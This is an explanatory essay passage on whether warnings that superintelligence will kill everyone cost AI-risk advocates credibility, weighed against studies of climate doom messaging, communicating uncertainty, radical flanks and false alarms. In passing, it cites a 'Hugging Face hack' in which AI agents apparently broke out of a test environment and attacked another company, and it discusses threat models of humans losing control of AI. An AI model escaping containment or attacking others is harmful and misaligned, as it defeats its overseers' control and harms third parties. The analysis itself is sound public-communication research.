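There is very little direct evidence on whether the extinction message costs its advocates credibility with the public. The message tests measured which warnings people found compelling, but a person can find a warning unconvincing without thinking less of whoever gave it. Engagious's focus groups come closest to measuring trust. The Hugging Face hack seemed to persuade participants in those groups more than the executives' warnings had, perhaps because they could be alarmed by it without trusting anyone's forecast.

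To test the critics' theory properly, researchers would have to measure whether distrust of one claim spreads to others. One group could read an expert's statement that superintelligence will kill everyone, while another reads the same expert's statement that it could. Both groups would then rate how much they believed a more modest claim from that expert, such as that AI companies don't report enough of their security failures. If the group that read "will" believed this claim less, the extinction message would be reducing the trust its advocates need when they make other claims.

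## What happened when other dangers were described in the starkest terms?

Nobody seems to have tested whether saying that everyone will die makes people distrust an AI expert's other claims. But researchers in other fields have tested whether gloomy messages make people deny climate change, whether statisticians who admit doubt lose trust, whether radical campaigners hurt moderate ones, and whether people ignore warnings after a run of false alarms.

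The results apply only partly to AI. Survivors of heatwaves and ice storms can describe them, but extinction would leave no survivors. The public also can't check a forecast about superintelligence the way it can check a weather forecast the next morning. And most of the experiments concern whether people take a danger seriously at all, while Greenblatt and Yudkowsky both take misaligned AI seriously but disagree about how many people it would kill.

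### Gloomy messages about the climate

The best-known evidence that dire warnings backfire comes from two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011 as *Apocalypse Soon?*. They reasoned that many people believe the world is just, orderly and stable, and that when news of a coming catastrophe threatens this belief, people protect it by denying or discounting the catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages in a similar way.

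The first experiment involved 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences online before answering questions about the climate. Half of them worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the rest on sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail", meant to weaken it.

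Among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism about climate change if they made the problem seem unsolvable, but reduced it if they offered a solution. People with a weak belief didn't show this pattern. Willer concluded that scientists should use less apocalyptic language and present solutions. The result supports presenting solutions more than it supports toning down the language, because the messages that reduced scepticism were dire too. For AI, that would be a reason not to tell people they are doomed whatever they do, but it wouldn't rule out telling them that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book hints at a solution, which is not to build one.

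But 142 people are too few to settle much. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, called the original studies too small to detect such effects reliably. They proposed repeating the work with 6,860 participants.

Some evidence that fear works has also failed to replicate. A 2018 study found that a threatening message about climate change made people see more risk and feel readier to become activists. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the study with the same materials and a similar sample. They couldn't reproduce those effects, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Campaigners on either side of the AI dispute could cite the climate study that suits them, but neither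 study would be a safe guide.

A far larger experiment suggests that the effect of stark warnings depends on what campaigners want people to do. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage instead.

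The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact on social media. They also gave participants up to eight pages of a tedious task, which was to find numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The team paid for a real tree for every page a participant finished.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten approaches. But it seems to have made people plant fewer trees, and it appeared to lower support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change.

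In the sharing task, participants chose whether to share a fact about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions, not the gloomy message itself. The result is therefore evidence that alarmed people will do something easy, but it doesn't show that alarming posts spread faster.

Participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of time or patience, since the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest to get through. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for this. They also raise the possibility that people felt a few trees were futile against such an enormous problem. Someone who has just read that superintelligence will kill everyone could feel the same about writing to their representative.

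The policy result is the most worrying for AI campaigners who want new laws. Average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, so the doubters who reacted badly were a minority. The public has been much less convinced that AI could cause extinction. If people who doubt the danger of AI react as climate doubters did, a gloomy message could lose support among the people campaigners need to persuade.

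This result is less secure than the others because Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated most participants' initial beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking them beforehand. It also may not apply to AI. Many people who doubt climate change have heard about it for decades and may have taken a political side, while someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone may never have thought about it.

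The experiment also compared a gloomy message with an unrelated text, not with a milder account of the same danger. Greenblatt therefore can't learn from it whether "about half of us would die" would win more support than "everyone dies".

In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the effects on American participants. The academics predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims in the AI dispute about which wording will get people to act.

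### Does admitting doubt reduce trust?

A speaker who gives a probability instead of saying "everyone will die" might seem more honest, or might seem uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) looked for such effects in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or how much the planet had warmed. Some saw only the number. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a sentence saying the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average trust ratings, with higher figures meaning more trust.

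| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the sentence reduced trust by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the range did slightly reduce trust in the number but made almost no difference to trust in the source. The sentence had a moderate effect on trust in the number and a small one on trust in the source.

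In the third experiment, some participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range between 17,000 and 215,000. Although the range was very wide, they trusted the number about as much as people who saw no range. Participants who saw the same range written as "±99,000" trusted the number less, but their trust in the civil servants who produced it was not significantly lower.

The researchers then used a real news story on the BBC's website, which showed some readers an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with Covid-19 figures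 and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

If this holds for AI, an adviser would keep more of a senator's trust by saying "I think the chance is between 20% and 60%" than by saying "nobody really knows". Critics who urged MIRI to say that the outcome is uncertain were recommending the way of expressing doubt that seems to reduce trust more.

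But the experiments tested doubt about present facts, and people may react differently to doubt about the future. A statistical office can count tigers or the unemployed, and its range reflects the limits of that measurement. Greenblatt's 25% is his own judgment about something that has never happened, and a sceptical senator could fairly ask where the number came from.

An AI adviser can also be confident about one claim and unsure of another, as Christiano is much surer about the loss of control than about the deaths. The experiments didn't test messages that combine confidence and doubt in this way. Admitting doubt about the deaths might make listeners trust the warning about loss of control more, or it might make them doubt that warning too.

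Speakers who admit doubt may keep people's trust but reach fewer of them. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. This is only a correlation, and a celebrity's forecast might spread widely with or without caveats. But it fits Rohin Shah's worry that few people would read a careful reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

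### Do radicals help moderates?

Blunt speakers might make other campaigners seem reasonable, even if they persuade few people themselves. MIRI presents itself as the blunt voice among organisations that speak mildly, so it could help the others in this way. But its bluntness could also make the whole movement look unhinged.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant first read about an invented campaign group with either radical or moderate demands and either radical or moderate tactics. Then everyone read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

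One experiment was about animal rights and the other about the climate. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged energy companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the *moderate* group, out of 100.

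| First group's demand | First group was peaceful | First group was violent |
|---|---|---|
| Phase out fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End their use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Violent tactics raised support for the moderate group by about four points, while radical demands made no significant difference. The animal rights experiment gave the same result for support, although participants there identified somewhat more with the moderate group after reading about radical demands. Simpson and colleagues think violence made the moderates look less extreme by contrast, which led people to identify with them more and then support them more.

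The violent group itself lost support, and real violence can injure people, so these results don't justify violence. The result about demands matters more for AI. MIRI makes a radical demand, a worldwide shutdown, but pursues it through books, briefings and testimony. If these experiments are a guide, that does little to help more moderate groups. It may also reduce support for MIRI, since in the animal rights experiment radical demands lowered average support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger fall than radical tactics caused.

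The experiments are more comforting for people who fear that MIRI will discredit them. Radical demands didn't reduce support for the moderates, and radical tactics didn't reduce support for climate policy in general. But participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to see. If they had read about the moderates weeks later, they might have remembered only that climate campaigners were extreme. Opponents can also deliberately treat moderates and radicals as one group.

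A more basic difference is that "everyone dies" is a forecast, not a demand or a tactic. A person can reject a ban on fossil fuels within a year and still believe what scientists say about warming. But a person who rejects MIRI's forecast may also reject the claim that AI could escape human control, which moderate groups rely on too. An experiment on AI could keep the first group's demands and tactics the same and change only its forecast, from "everyone will die" to "humans will lose control and about half will die".

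### When the warning doesn't come true

If campaigners predict a catastrophe that never arrives, people may ignore their next warning. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) studied this with a game about icy roads. Over many rounds, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

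In a study of 354 people, more false alarms made participants moderately less willing to act on the advice, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Research on real hazards suggests the same. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism by being open.

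People forgive some false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) cites the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean. People later judged it justified, even though the expected eruption never came. Officials who failed to warn of the deadly eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia faced lasting criticism. The paper argues that people lose patience mostly when they read an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and it recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk.

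It is too early to call Yudkowsky and Soares's title a false alarm, because it is about what happens *if* somebody builds a superintelligence, and nobody has. But listeners may forget the condition and count every year that humanity survives against the warning.

Forecasts with dates, such as those Soares and Hubinger made in 2026 for the next ten years, put the forecaster's credibility at greater risk. If everyone is still alive in 2036, someone who had said 10% would lose hardly any credibility, because they gave survival a 90% chance. Someone who had said 50% would deserve a little less trust, and someone who had said flatly that we would all be dead would deserve much less. That is a practical reason to give a number, but it helps only if listeners remember the number. If a headline turns Hubinger's "over 10%" into "AI will kill us all", people could remember him as having been wrong.

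Forecasts of extinction also have the problem that, unlike with forecasts about ice, nobody would be left to see them come true, so the public record of them can contain only misses. Rode and Fischbeck observe that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and are "observed only in their failure". If a forecast said that humans would lose control but many would survive, the survivors could see that it was right, though too late to act on it.

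Advocates could build a better record by making smaller predictions that people can check. For example, someone who had predicted that AI agents would soon break out of a test environment and attack another company would have gained credibility from the Hugging Face hack. That would be a good reason to take their warnings about losing control of AI seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of how many people would die afterwards.
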